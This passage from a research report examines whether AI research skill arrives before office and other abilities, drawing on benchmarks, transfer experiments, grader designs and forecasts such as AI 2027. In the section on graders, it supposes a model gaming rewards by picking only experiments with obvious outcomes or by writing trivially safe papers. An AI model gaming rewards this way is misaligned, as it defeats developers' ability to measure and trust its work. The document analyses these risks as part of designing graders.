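| Budget | 3,000 GPU-hours | Six days, $3,000 for the model, $100 or $500 for GPUs | 40 GPU-hours, at most 120 hours in total |
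| Human comparison | A successful published method | Standards of a leading conference | Best of at least two experts with the same budget |
| Main result | 15% of the human gain | Two rejections | 2.3 times the expert's compute efficiency |

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback. If an experiment takes an hour of GPU time, the Researcher can learn from up to 40 results. A bad choice wastes an hour, and the Researcher usually sees the mistake in the next score. In that respect, TasteVal is closer to the speedruns and PostTrainBench than to the shadow evaluations, where an agent that wrongly drops a hypothesis may never find out.

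Feedback can't explain the poor results on InnovationEval, where the agents could also measure their progress and had 75 times as much GPU time. InnovationEval required them to find something new, whereas a Researcher in TasteVal can do well by choosing and adjusting known techniques, as the best agents did in the optimiser speedrun. The human standard is also much lower in TasteVal, since it is easier to beat what an expert can do with 40 GPU-hours than to match a method that was good enough to publish.

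The age of the models may explain some of the difference, but it is probably not the main reason. The shadow evaluations mainly used Opus 4.8, and InnovationEval's fair comparison used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all older than Opus 5.5. If TasteVal's recent trend is right, a model released three months before Opus 5.5 would have a multiplier of about 1.15, roughly level with the experts. That would still be far better than the two rejected papers suggest.

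Researchers could test these explanations. They could give Opus 5.5 the two shadow questions to see how much a newer model helps, although one of the original papers is now public. They could also hide the validation scores in TasteVal until the end to see how much the models depend on quick feedback. If the models then lost their advantage over the experts, their taste would mostly consist of reacting well to scores.

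Results on ordinary work also suggest that high benchmark scores don't carry over fully to less clearly defined tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

### Graders for research judgement

To train the missing judgement with reinforcement learning, a developer would need a grader for it. A shadow evaluation cost about $1,400 in model use and GPU time, so 100 updates with 128 attempts each would cost about $18 million. A leading developer could afford that, but expert reviewers are too slow to grade the 12,800 papers it would produce. Each attempt takes six days, so running the updates one after another would take 600 days. The grader would therefore have to be automatic, and the projects would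 have to be much shorter.

One option is to have a model score work against a rubric, a list of written criteria such as whether the data are adequate and whether the conclusions follow. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because the AI reviewers identified faults that the agents failed to correct. If judging research is easier than doing it, a reliable judge could provide the reward.

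Their results show how such a grader could fail. All ten of the agent's self-reviews of the detector paper gave it 4 out of 10, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same mark. Marking each criterion separately, or comparing papers directly, would distinguish more between attempts. Another tool recommended accepting versions of both papers, which the experts rejected, so training on its scores would have reinforced bad research. The agents responded to criticism by narrowing their claims, so a rubric that only penalises unsupported claims could teach a model to write correct but trivial papers.

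The experts rejected both papers, so the shadow evaluations can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject nearly everything. A developer should therefore test a rubric grader on good papers as well as bad ones before using it.

A developer could also train a grader to predict experts' preferences. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, written with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair. The team estimates that another researcher would match the benchmark's choice only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Agreement is probably lower on ordinary proposals, because the team looked for cases on which people agree. Random disagreement would slow training, but a shared prejudice would be worse because the model would learn it. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, TASTE scores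 models on experts' preferences, not on the results of running the experiments.

Forecasts avoid that problem. Before each experiment, the model would state a probability *p* that a change will help, and its reward would be

reward = 1 − (outcome − *p*)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the change helps and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% earns 0.96 if the change helps and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always earns 0.75. A model gets the highest average reward by giving its honest estimate. The developer needs no expert, and the reward arrives as soon as the experiment ends.

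However, a model that chooses its own experiments could earn a nearly perfect score by running only those with obvious results, so the developer would have to choose the experiments or add a separate reward for useful ones. Ko and colleagues' predictor of program output is some evidence that models can learn to forecast. But it was much less accurate on new contests, and researchers most need good forecasts for unfamiliar ideas.

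Later citations could show which research other people found useful. *TastyBench* uses them to test models' judgement. It takes 200 papers from early 2024, fits a straight line to each paper's citations over time and ranks the papers by slope. A paper that goes from 10 to 20 to 30 citations in successive months has a slope of 10 a month. *TastyBench* uses this measure partly because it favours efficiency improvements that others can quickly adopt.

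That preference would be a drawback in training because it would push models towards the kind of work they already do best. Citations also depend on the authors' fame and on fashion. They take months to accumulate, and an unpublished idea has none. A developer would therefore have to train one model to predict citations and use its predictions to reward a second model. The second model might learn to imitate popular papers.

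If a modest, reliable proposal received almost as much reward as an important one, even an accurate grader would give the model little incentive to take risks, as in Si and colleagues' experiment.

Judgement learned from one grader also may not help with other research. In a forum discussion, a critic objected that *TASTE* gives Anthropic a target for improving research taste in general. One of the benchmark's creators replied that training on one hard-to-check research benchmark may not carry over to others, and that models would be much stronger by now if this were easy. The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because developers may have only recently begun to try, and a company that succeeded would have little reason to publish its method.

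## What the cases share, and how far training carries over

The table compares the main cases so far. In the test-only cases, the researchers did not change the models' weights, although a developer may have trained the models on similar work before release.

| Case | What the grader scores | Length of an attempt | Training | Main result | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | Correctness and speed of a kernel | Four rounds of revision | Reinforcement learning | Correct kernels from 11% to 46% of attempts | New kernels in the same style |
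| CUDA Agent | Correctness and speed of a kernel | Up to 150 turns | Reinforcement learning | Beats torch.compile on 96.8% of problems, up from 27.2% | KernelBench |
| Yang's contest models | Contest score | Under a second for the quickest programs | Reinforcement learning | 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The contests used in training |
| Zhou's small datasets | Contest rank | About five minutes of running programs | Reinforcement learning | Three medals to six in 22 contests | Other Kaggle contests |
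| ML-AutoResearch | Score on a machine-learning task | A fixed number of turns | Imitation | 0.126 to 0.420 on MLAgentBench | Other machine-learning tasks |
| Si's research ideas | Result of the idea's experiment | 25 minutes on eight GPUs | Reinforcement learning | Higher average, no clear rise in the best | The same research problem |
| RSI-Dojo | Skill of the model the agent trains | Up to five hours | Imitation | 13.1% to 30.0% | PostTrainBench |
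| METR's speedrun | Training time of a small language model | Up to five days | Test only | 1.5% faster | Same task |
| Optimiser speedrun | Training steps needed | 8.7 days for the best run | Test only | 3,290 steps to 2,726 | Same task |
| InnovationEval | Gain from a new training method | 3,000 GPU-hours | Test only | 15% of the human gain | Same task |
| Shadow evaluations | A research paper | Six days | Test only | Two rejections | Same task |
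| TasteVal | Results of the chosen experiments | Up to 120 hours | Test only | 2.3 times the experts' compute efficiency | Same task |

These results can't show which part of research is easiest to train, because they are measured in different units, such as three extra medals and a rise of 35 points in correct kernels.

The length of an attempt largely explains how each team trained its model. Most teams that used reinforcement learning had attempts that took minutes, while Gao's team, whose attempts took up to five hours, used imitation. When attempts took days, researchers only tested models. The evidence on training therefore comes from the shorter parts of research.

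Training also did more to prevent failures than to produce outstanding results. Agents finished more tasks and wrote more code that worked. But the best ideas from Si's model were not clearly better after training, and GPT-5's kernels improved much more in correctness than in speed. CUDA Agent is the main exception, since its kernels also became much faster.

The results in the table show that practice on research tasks raises scores on similar research tasks, but none of them covers office work, law or medicine. Whether such practice also changes which abilities arrive first depends on how it affects performance on other kinds of tasks, and the most direct evidence on that comes from models trained on games, mathematics and code.

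### Training in one environment and testing in others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an agent in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. WebShop simulates an online shop, Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, ALFWorld has household tasks, and SciWorld has laboratory experiments. All four use text only. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and each training run lasted 150 updates.

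The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the team first had it imitate example attempts from every environment except Sokoban. The table gives success rates after this step and after reinforcement learning in each environment.

| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
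| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Each agent improved by 20 to 61 points where it trained, and all twelve of the other scores fell. The average loss elsewhere was between a tenth and a sixth of the gain. (The paper gives WebShop's score after ALFWorld training as 30.5% in one place and 17.8% in another, but it fell in either case.)

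Some practice in an environment protected the model's skill there when it later trained on another. Without the imitation step, training on Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0%, a much larger fall than the one in the table. The imitation examples for WebShop and ALFWorld were the model's own attempts, including failures, so the protection didn't require good solutions. Skill at Sokoban, which the examples left out, became more vulnerable. Training on WebShop cut Sokoban success by about a third after the imitation step, but barely changed it without that step.

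Large developers train on many kinds of task, so they can probably avoid most of these losses. The study is a better guide to what happens to skills that a developer leaves out altogether.

The environments also differed in how much training in them damaged other skills. SciWorld and Sokoban, where the agent reads long descriptions and needs many steps, preserved other skills best. Realism mattered little, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less harm than the household tasks. To test the effect of longer descriptions, the team added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of the attempts. Success in the other environments was 6% to 43% higher than after training without the details. Research environments have long logs and many steps, so training in them may preserve other skills fairly well, though a ranking of only four environments would fit many other explanations.

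### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of subjects in *Breaking Barriers*. They took 18 open models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with the model it started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, and questions that need specialist knowledge of fields such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

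These averages are fragile. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subjects. Three models lost between 23 and 28 points each in other subjects, which together accounts for more than the entire average loss there. The remaining 15 gained about 1.2 points in their own subjects and 1.3 in the others, so they showed no sign of an effect specific to their own subjects.

The paper's controlled experiment is better evidence because it changed only the training data. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from one of the three areas. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and programming, but both it and the copy trained on programming got worse at the knowledge questions. Skills seem to carry over between subjects whose solutions follow exact steps, but much less from those subjects to law or medicine.

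The third copy, trained on knowledge questions, got worse at them and better at mathematics, so building environments for an ability doesn't guarantee that the ability improves. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions have too little in common for practice on some to help with others.

Transfer also depends on the starting model. Training on mathematics raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's mathematics score by 3.1 points but lowered its score in other subjects by 1.8. With the same method, Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other subjects. Size alone didn't seem to improve transfer, since the larger versions of a model gained more in the subjects they were trained on than in others. The models in the study had at most 32 billion weights and are far weaker than current ones.

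Research engineering is mostly programming and measurement. If the same pattern holds, training on it should help more with other software work and spreadsheets than with reviewing contracts. Office work includes all of these, so the benefit would vary by task.

### More environments, wider gains

Training in many environments may avoid some of this narrowness. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 small environments that generate problems such as sorting a list, finding an integral or solving a Sudoku. The model must solve each problem without running code, and a program checks its answer. Each environment adds a harder level when the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right.

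To measure transfer, the team set aside 50 environments and generated 50 test problems from each. It then trained copies of four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining environments. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. The single environment was multiplication, and the set of four added division, sorting and a number game.

For all four models, accuracy in the 50 unseen environments rose with each larger training set. The improvement came from variety rather than from the number of problems, since a single environment can already generate unlimited multiplication problems.

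Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on six public benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. The model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had stopped improving on its original data of about 136,000 problems. Training on the new environments took about 1,100 GPU-hours and raised its average score by 3.37 points. Another group had continued the original training for about 3,600 GPU-hours and gained 0.49 points. The two runs also differed in other training details, so the variety of environments may not explain the whole gap.

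The 50 unseen environments are puzzles of the same general type as the training puzzles, and the public benchmarks also test exact reasoning. The study therefore shows that variety improves transfer within a broad field, but it doesn't test transfer to office work. It suggests that a thousand different research tasks would teach more general research skill than a thousand variants of one kernel problem.

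### Whether one general ability explains most differences

Current models' benchmark scores tend to rise together, whereas one might expect very uneven abilities if training were as specific as the four-environment study suggests. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, but a later paragraph on the same page swaps the two numbers.

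Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find what the benchmarks have in common. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it works as a measure of general ability.

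The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at computer use and other agent tasks but weak at understanding images and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the ranking may no longer hold. The pattern fits Anthropic's early focus on agents that write code, and is some evidence that a developer's choices shape what its models are good at.

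The large first component may reflect one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Suppose one set of environments adds 10 points a year to programming and an unrelated set adds 10 points a year to law, with no transfer between them. A 2026 model would still beat a 2024 model at both, and the two scores would be almost perfectly correlated.

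Comparing models from the same period removes much of this problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this for four older tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Models released | Number of models | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

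The last group includes the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The decline would fit a shift towards more specialised training, but four models are far too few to establish that. With only four models, the first component must capture at least a third of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common. The best models were also near the maximum score on some of these tests, so chance accounted for more of the remaining differences.

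Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. Three of them sped up when reasoning models appeared: Epoch AI's general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, the trend was roughly two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for others. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

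Models taking WeirdML V2 get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on this kind of work in reinforcement learning. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers deliberately trained models to do and which programs can easily grade. This difference is what one would expect if training mainly improves the skills it targets. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before the change, so a moderate acceleration would be hard to detect.

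### Time horizons in different domains

Correlations show whether the same models do well on different tests, but not how far one ability lags behind another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares levels of ability by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer:

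odds of success = *e* to the power of [*β* × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)],

where *β* measures how strongly length affects difficulty. When a task is as long as the time horizon, the odds are even. METR used a *β* of about 0.6 for benchmarks that publish only an overall score. At that value, a model succeeds on about 35% of tasks twice as long as its time horizon.

| Domain, early to mid-2025 | Time horizon | Rate of improvement |
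|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

Newer models have exceeded the absolute time horizons in the 2025 comparison. It put the horizon for software and research tasks at about 100 minutes, while METR later estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. The relative gaps may also have changed, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose list of updates ends in May 2026, still refers readers to the 2025 comparison. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

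A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. If both domains double every four months, computer use reaches each level about two years after software. That is a large lag between two skills of the same models, and computer use is closer to office work than software is.

The similar growth rates are harder to interpret, because a shared cause, such as larger models, could have raised both skills, or developers could have worked on each separately. A lag can also come from one missing skill. In the study that introduced OSWorld, a test of desktop work, inaccurate mouse clicks caused about 75% of the failures examined. Training models to click accurately might have closed much of the gap quickly, even if nothing else about them had improved.

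METR's comparison has weaknesses of its own. OSWorld had no separate results for easy and hard tasks, so its time horizon is very uncertain. Benchmarks also take few resources to run and score, which makes it easy to raise scores on them with reinforcement learning. METR names management and nursing as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and both depend mostly on skills that none of these benchmarks test.

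### How transfer can change the order

These invented numbers illustrate how targeting and transfer interact. Suppose AI research skill is 30 points short of being useful and office skill is 20 points short. General progress adds 10 points a year to both, and targeted environments add another 15 a year to research. Research skill becomes useful after 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 years. If none of the targeted gain carries over to office work, office skill becomes useful after 20 ÷ 10 = 2 years, so research skill arrives first despite starting further behind.

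If a share *r* of the targeted gain transfers to office work, then

years until office skill is useful = 20 ÷ (10 + 15*r*).

| Share that transfers | Research skill | Office skill | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 1.2 years | 2.35 years | Research |
| 0 | 1.2 years | 2 years | Research |
| 44% | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | Both together |
| 50% | 1.2 years | 1.14 years | Office work |
| 100% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | Office work |

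The order therefore depends on transfer as well as on targeting. With these numbers, it reverses when about 44% of the targeted gain transfers.

Most of the transfer measured in controlled experiments was below that level. In the four-environment study, transfer was between about −10% and −16%. When Hu and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the change in other subjects was −58% of the gain in mathematics for one model and +22% for another. But the open models in their study trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics, so transfer between closely related skills may exceed 100%. In the example, AI could become useful for an office task that resembles programming before it becomes useful for research, while a task that resembles legal work would come later.

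Faster general progress also favours office work, because office skill started closer to being useful. Even without any transfer, office skill would arrive first if general progress exceeded 30 points a year instead of 10, or if targeted office training added more than 6.7 points a year. Suppliers already sell many environments for office work.

We don't yet know how much research training carries over to office work. A developer could measure this by adding office tasks to the comparison suggested earlier between models trained with and without research environments. Repeating the comparison with larger models would show whether the transfer grows with size, which matters because nearly all the controlled experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

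## Whether AI research skill arrives before other abilities

Many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that AI will become good at AI research before it can do most other jobs. The likely order depends on transfer, but also on what developers want, what their models can practise and how AI research differs from other work.

The arrival of an ability can mean either that models become able to do a kind of work or that people start using them for it. A bank that wants AI to handle its office work must first settle privacy and liability questions, while an AI developer can give a new model to its own researchers as soon as training ends. AI could therefore change AI research before it changes office work, even if it becomes able to do office work first.

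### The four premises

The argument that AI research skill will arrive first starts with developers' incentive to automate their own work. A developer earns a fee when its model does a customer's accounts, but a model that speeds up research can improve every product the developer sells afterwards. The developer can also keep that benefit to itself for a while. Anthropic evidently thinks so, since it removed evidence from METR's review to avoid helping competitors move faster.

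Developers also have the experts and the computation, and a large programme of research tasks would use only a tiny part of a leading developer's budget. Much of the work is verifiable, at least in writing kernels and speeding up training code, but choosing research questions is not. The last premise is that the gains stay partly specific to research, which the transfer experiments suggest is true for small models.

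Another version of the argument does not depend on targeted training. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball asks readers to accept that AI research consists largely of optimising software, running experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. If so, models that companies train to program better for commercial reasons will also get better at research. Research skill would then arrive soon after coding skill and before abilities that have little to do with software.

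### How the argument developed

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, centred his forecasts on AI that could automate science. He called it PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He focused on it mainly because it could transform the world even if it was narrower than a general intelligence. That potential impact doesn't show that research will be easier to automate than other work.

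Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, also for Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into an economic model. In it, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, with research modeled separately from the production of goods and services. Davidson expects early effects because AI can speed up research by doing some of the tasks, long before it can do all of them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He described this research as reading papers, thinking of ideas, testing them and interpreting the results. A person can do all of this on a computer, without the laboratories and physical work that slow other sciences.

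*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) added another factor, the developer's choice of which abilities to prioritize. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on models that can speed up AI research because it wants to beat both its American competitors and China. The company's new model at the end of 2025 is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, compared this passage with actual events.

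Targeted environments matter most to the *AI 2027* version of the argument, in which OpenBrain deliberately makes its model unusually good at research. Aschenbrenner's reason is based on the nature of the work, so it would hold even if no developer built such environments.

### The case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the opposite order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They start with how much research contributes to the economy. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and they attribute only about 0.4 points of that to private and public research, and the rest to sources such as more equipment, better management and experience on the job.

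They also estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. At that ratio, automating 5% of all paid work would replace as much labour, by cost, as automating all research. They conclude that developers will earn more from agents that browse the web and use office software than from models that assist scientists.

The figures describe research in general, and a company's research on its own product is a special case. Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the value of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it. But a developer that finds a better training method can keep it secret and use it in every later model. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI improving AI is the best reason to expect an exception, but doubt there will be one, mainly because experiments also need computation, which the next section covers.

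Customer demand is still a good reason to expect office skills early. Suppliers report more demand for coding and office environments than for research environments, and customers can pay for office work immediately. But if research environments cost so little, a developer can use both kinds. Demand would reverse the order only if developers improved office skills so quickly that research training could not keep up.

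#### Whether a researcher needs broad abilities

Erdil and Barnett also think research jobs are harder to automate than they look. They listed 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations and found that many require physical work or complex computer use.

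One argument is that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most routine jobs, because it would have to plan long projects, work with other people and use ordinary software. On this view, office automation would come before the automation of research.

This argument is weaker for AI research than for medical science. The tasks that their list rules out include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, which AI researchers don't do. Some of the other missing abilities have also improved since GPT-4.5. For example, Claude Fable 5 worked on one problem for more than eight days in Prime Intellect's optimiser speedrun.

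The inference also concerns the whole job, but a developer benefits as soon as models can do part of a researcher's work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, although it could not replace the company's researchers. Partial automation is useful in office work too, even if a model handles only invoices. Comparing partial automation of research with complete automation of office jobs would therefore unfairly favour the view that research skill arrives first.

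A broader form of the objection is that people become good researchers only after learning to read, plan, communicate and deal with vague instructions. Models' benchmark scores tend to rise together, which fits the idea that general ability comes first. But models don't learn skills in the same order as people. In early tests of desktop work, agents often failed because they clicked in the wrong place, even though the best models at the time could already solve hard mathematics problems.

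#### Slow experiments and judgement

Some of the most valuable research questions concern very large training runs, which give slow and expensive feedback. A full-scale experiment that used 10,000 GPUs for ten days would take 2.4 million GPU-hours and cost $6 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. One GRPO comparison of eight such attempts would cost $48 million, so a model can't learn this work through thousands of full-scale attempts.

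Human researchers can't learn it that way either. They usually test ideas on small models and try larger ones only when the results look good. Only some small-scale discoveries carry over. Muon did, from the NanoGPT speedrun to much larger models, but the supervision method that Anthropic's agents found did not.

Models can therefore practise small experiments with little compute but get little practice in judging which results will hold at full scale. A developer could reduce this gap by using records of its past runs to train a model to predict the outcome of a large run from the small experiments before it. The number of large runs would limit this training, and only the leading developers would have enough records.

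In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on work whose results can be verified, such as making AI systems faster and cheaper, and report that companies already use agents for this. They think research that requires the judgement to change direction or try an unconventional approach will take longer. The agents in their shadow evaluations failed at this kind of research.

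They add that more targeted training or better agent software might overcome these weaknesses, and that faster AI progress may not depend on open-ended research. TasteVal gives some support to a more optimistic view, but only for work with quick feedback. Kapoor and Narayanan's view is compatible with AI becoming skilled at research engineering early and at the rest of research late.

### Which abilities had arrived by late 2026

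AI models became good at contest mathematics before they acquired most research skills. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI announced its automated research intern 14 months later, which still worked under human direction.

General coding also came first, or at least became useful first. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. It also reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Research engineering followed closely because so much of it is programming.

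Cyber skills developed at about the same time as research engineering. *AI 2027* predicted that training environments for coding and web browsing would also make a model a good hacker. In a review of that prediction, the AI Futures Project judged that models were already very good at helping people hack, but was unsure how well they worked alone. Agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, so by then they could do some hacking on their own. These skills seem to have transferred from coding, although developers may also have trained models on security tasks.

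AI's ability to use ordinary office software developed more slowly than its ability to code. *AI 2027* predicted that agents advertised as personal assistants would struggle to find many users in 2025, and the graders judged this correct. In 2026, Hong tested six models on real work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Office work and research also overlap. Writing a status update, for example, is part of both. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of building tasks, so by this measure such writing was easier for them than much of the engineering. Where office work ranks therefore depends on whether it means writing a summary or running a company's accounts for a month.

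The table shows whether each part of AI research arrived before or after the ability at the top of the column. This ranking is a rough inference from different kinds of evidence, since no test has measured all of the abilities on one scale.

| Part of AI research | Contest mathematics | General coding | Cyber skills | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code and monitoring runs | Later | About the same time | About the same time | Earlier for most work with office software |
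| Choosing experiments with quick feedback | Later | Later | Probably later | Probably earlier |
| Inventing methods and judging open-ended results | Later | Later | Later | Unclear |

The capability in the last row had not fully arrived by November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found AI sped up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

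Research skill as a whole therefore did not arrive before other abilities. The parts closest to programming came early, but the parts that depend most on judgement are still behind mathematics and coding. This pattern fits the view that models improve fastest where a program can grade the work, but it doesn't show how much of the early progress came from training environments built for research.

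### How AI 2027's forecast turned out

*AI 2027* is a useful test because its forecasts had dates and numbers. The scenario is named after the year its creators thought was the single most likely for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in early 2026.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
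|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company reaches $500 billion | June | By October |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| How much AI speeds up work on AI software | Given as a multiple | Behind the forecast |

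Overall, the measured quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, while AI's contribution to research was behind. Forecasters in a separate survey made similar errors. They predicted a year-end score of 88% on the same coding test, when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

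Commercial value therefore arrived sooner, relative to expectations, than research skill did, as Erdil and Barnett's argument implies it would. But much of the revenue came from coding agents, which researchers also use, so that revenue isn't good evidence that office skills came first.

The research figure is also difficult to interpret because a wrong starting value can make a growth forecast look much too high. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The rate of improvement since then was closer to the forecast.

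The scenario was partly right about the order. Coding agents became widely useful before personal assistants did. Whether any model was "great at helping with AI research" by the end of 2025 depends on how much of research the phrase covers. The AI Futures Project points out that the scenario never predicted models would be great at all of it. However, the project was grading its own forecast, and the phrase is vague enough to allow a generous grade.

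In the forecast, research skill arrives early because a developer deliberately concentrates on it. The grading compares actual capabilities and revenue with the scenario, but it doesn't establish what any developer trained its models on. Models would also have succeeded early at coding if developers had only been trying to satisfy programmers.

By August 2026, the gap had narrowed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They considered the scenario's section on early 2026, which is about automated coding, very accurate, but its mid-2026 section mostly wrong, because China had not merged its AI projects. After METR's November review, the group concluded that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. A verdict on *AI 2027* therefore depends heavily on its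 date, since the assessment went from behind schedule to ahead of it in less than three months.

### Current forecasts and what they mean

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones that it defines by what a company would choose to do. METR's February forecast instead uses a share of the work.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians in April 2026: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
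| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI | November 2026: likely during 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026: 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| 99% automation | AI does 99% of AI research and development | February 2026: about 2032 |

The November forecasts come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The last row comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which appeared nine months before METR's review of Anthropic.

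With these milestones, research is almost certain to come first, because AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task also beats them at AI research, the skill that the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone covers. The forecasts therefore don't contradict Erdil and Barnett, who expect AI to do many routine jobs before it can fully take over research. To compare the two views, forecasters would need a milestone for ordinary work, such as a company preferring AI to its human payroll staff.

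The length of the gap between the milestones is more informative. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives before 2028 and a 50% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI does. If the second never comes before the first, it also arrives by then in about 71% of the cases where the first does. Even people who expect research skill first may expect other abilities to follow within months, because they think AI researchers would speed up the remaining work.

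*AI 2027* used a narrower milestone, the superhuman coder. Its *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system that carries out experiments but doesn't have to think of them or decide which matter most. Two of the forecasters expected the first such system to have at least the judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company, but the definition doesn't require it. The shadow evaluations suggest that skill at carrying out experiments and research judgement don't always occur together.

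#### How stable the forecasts are

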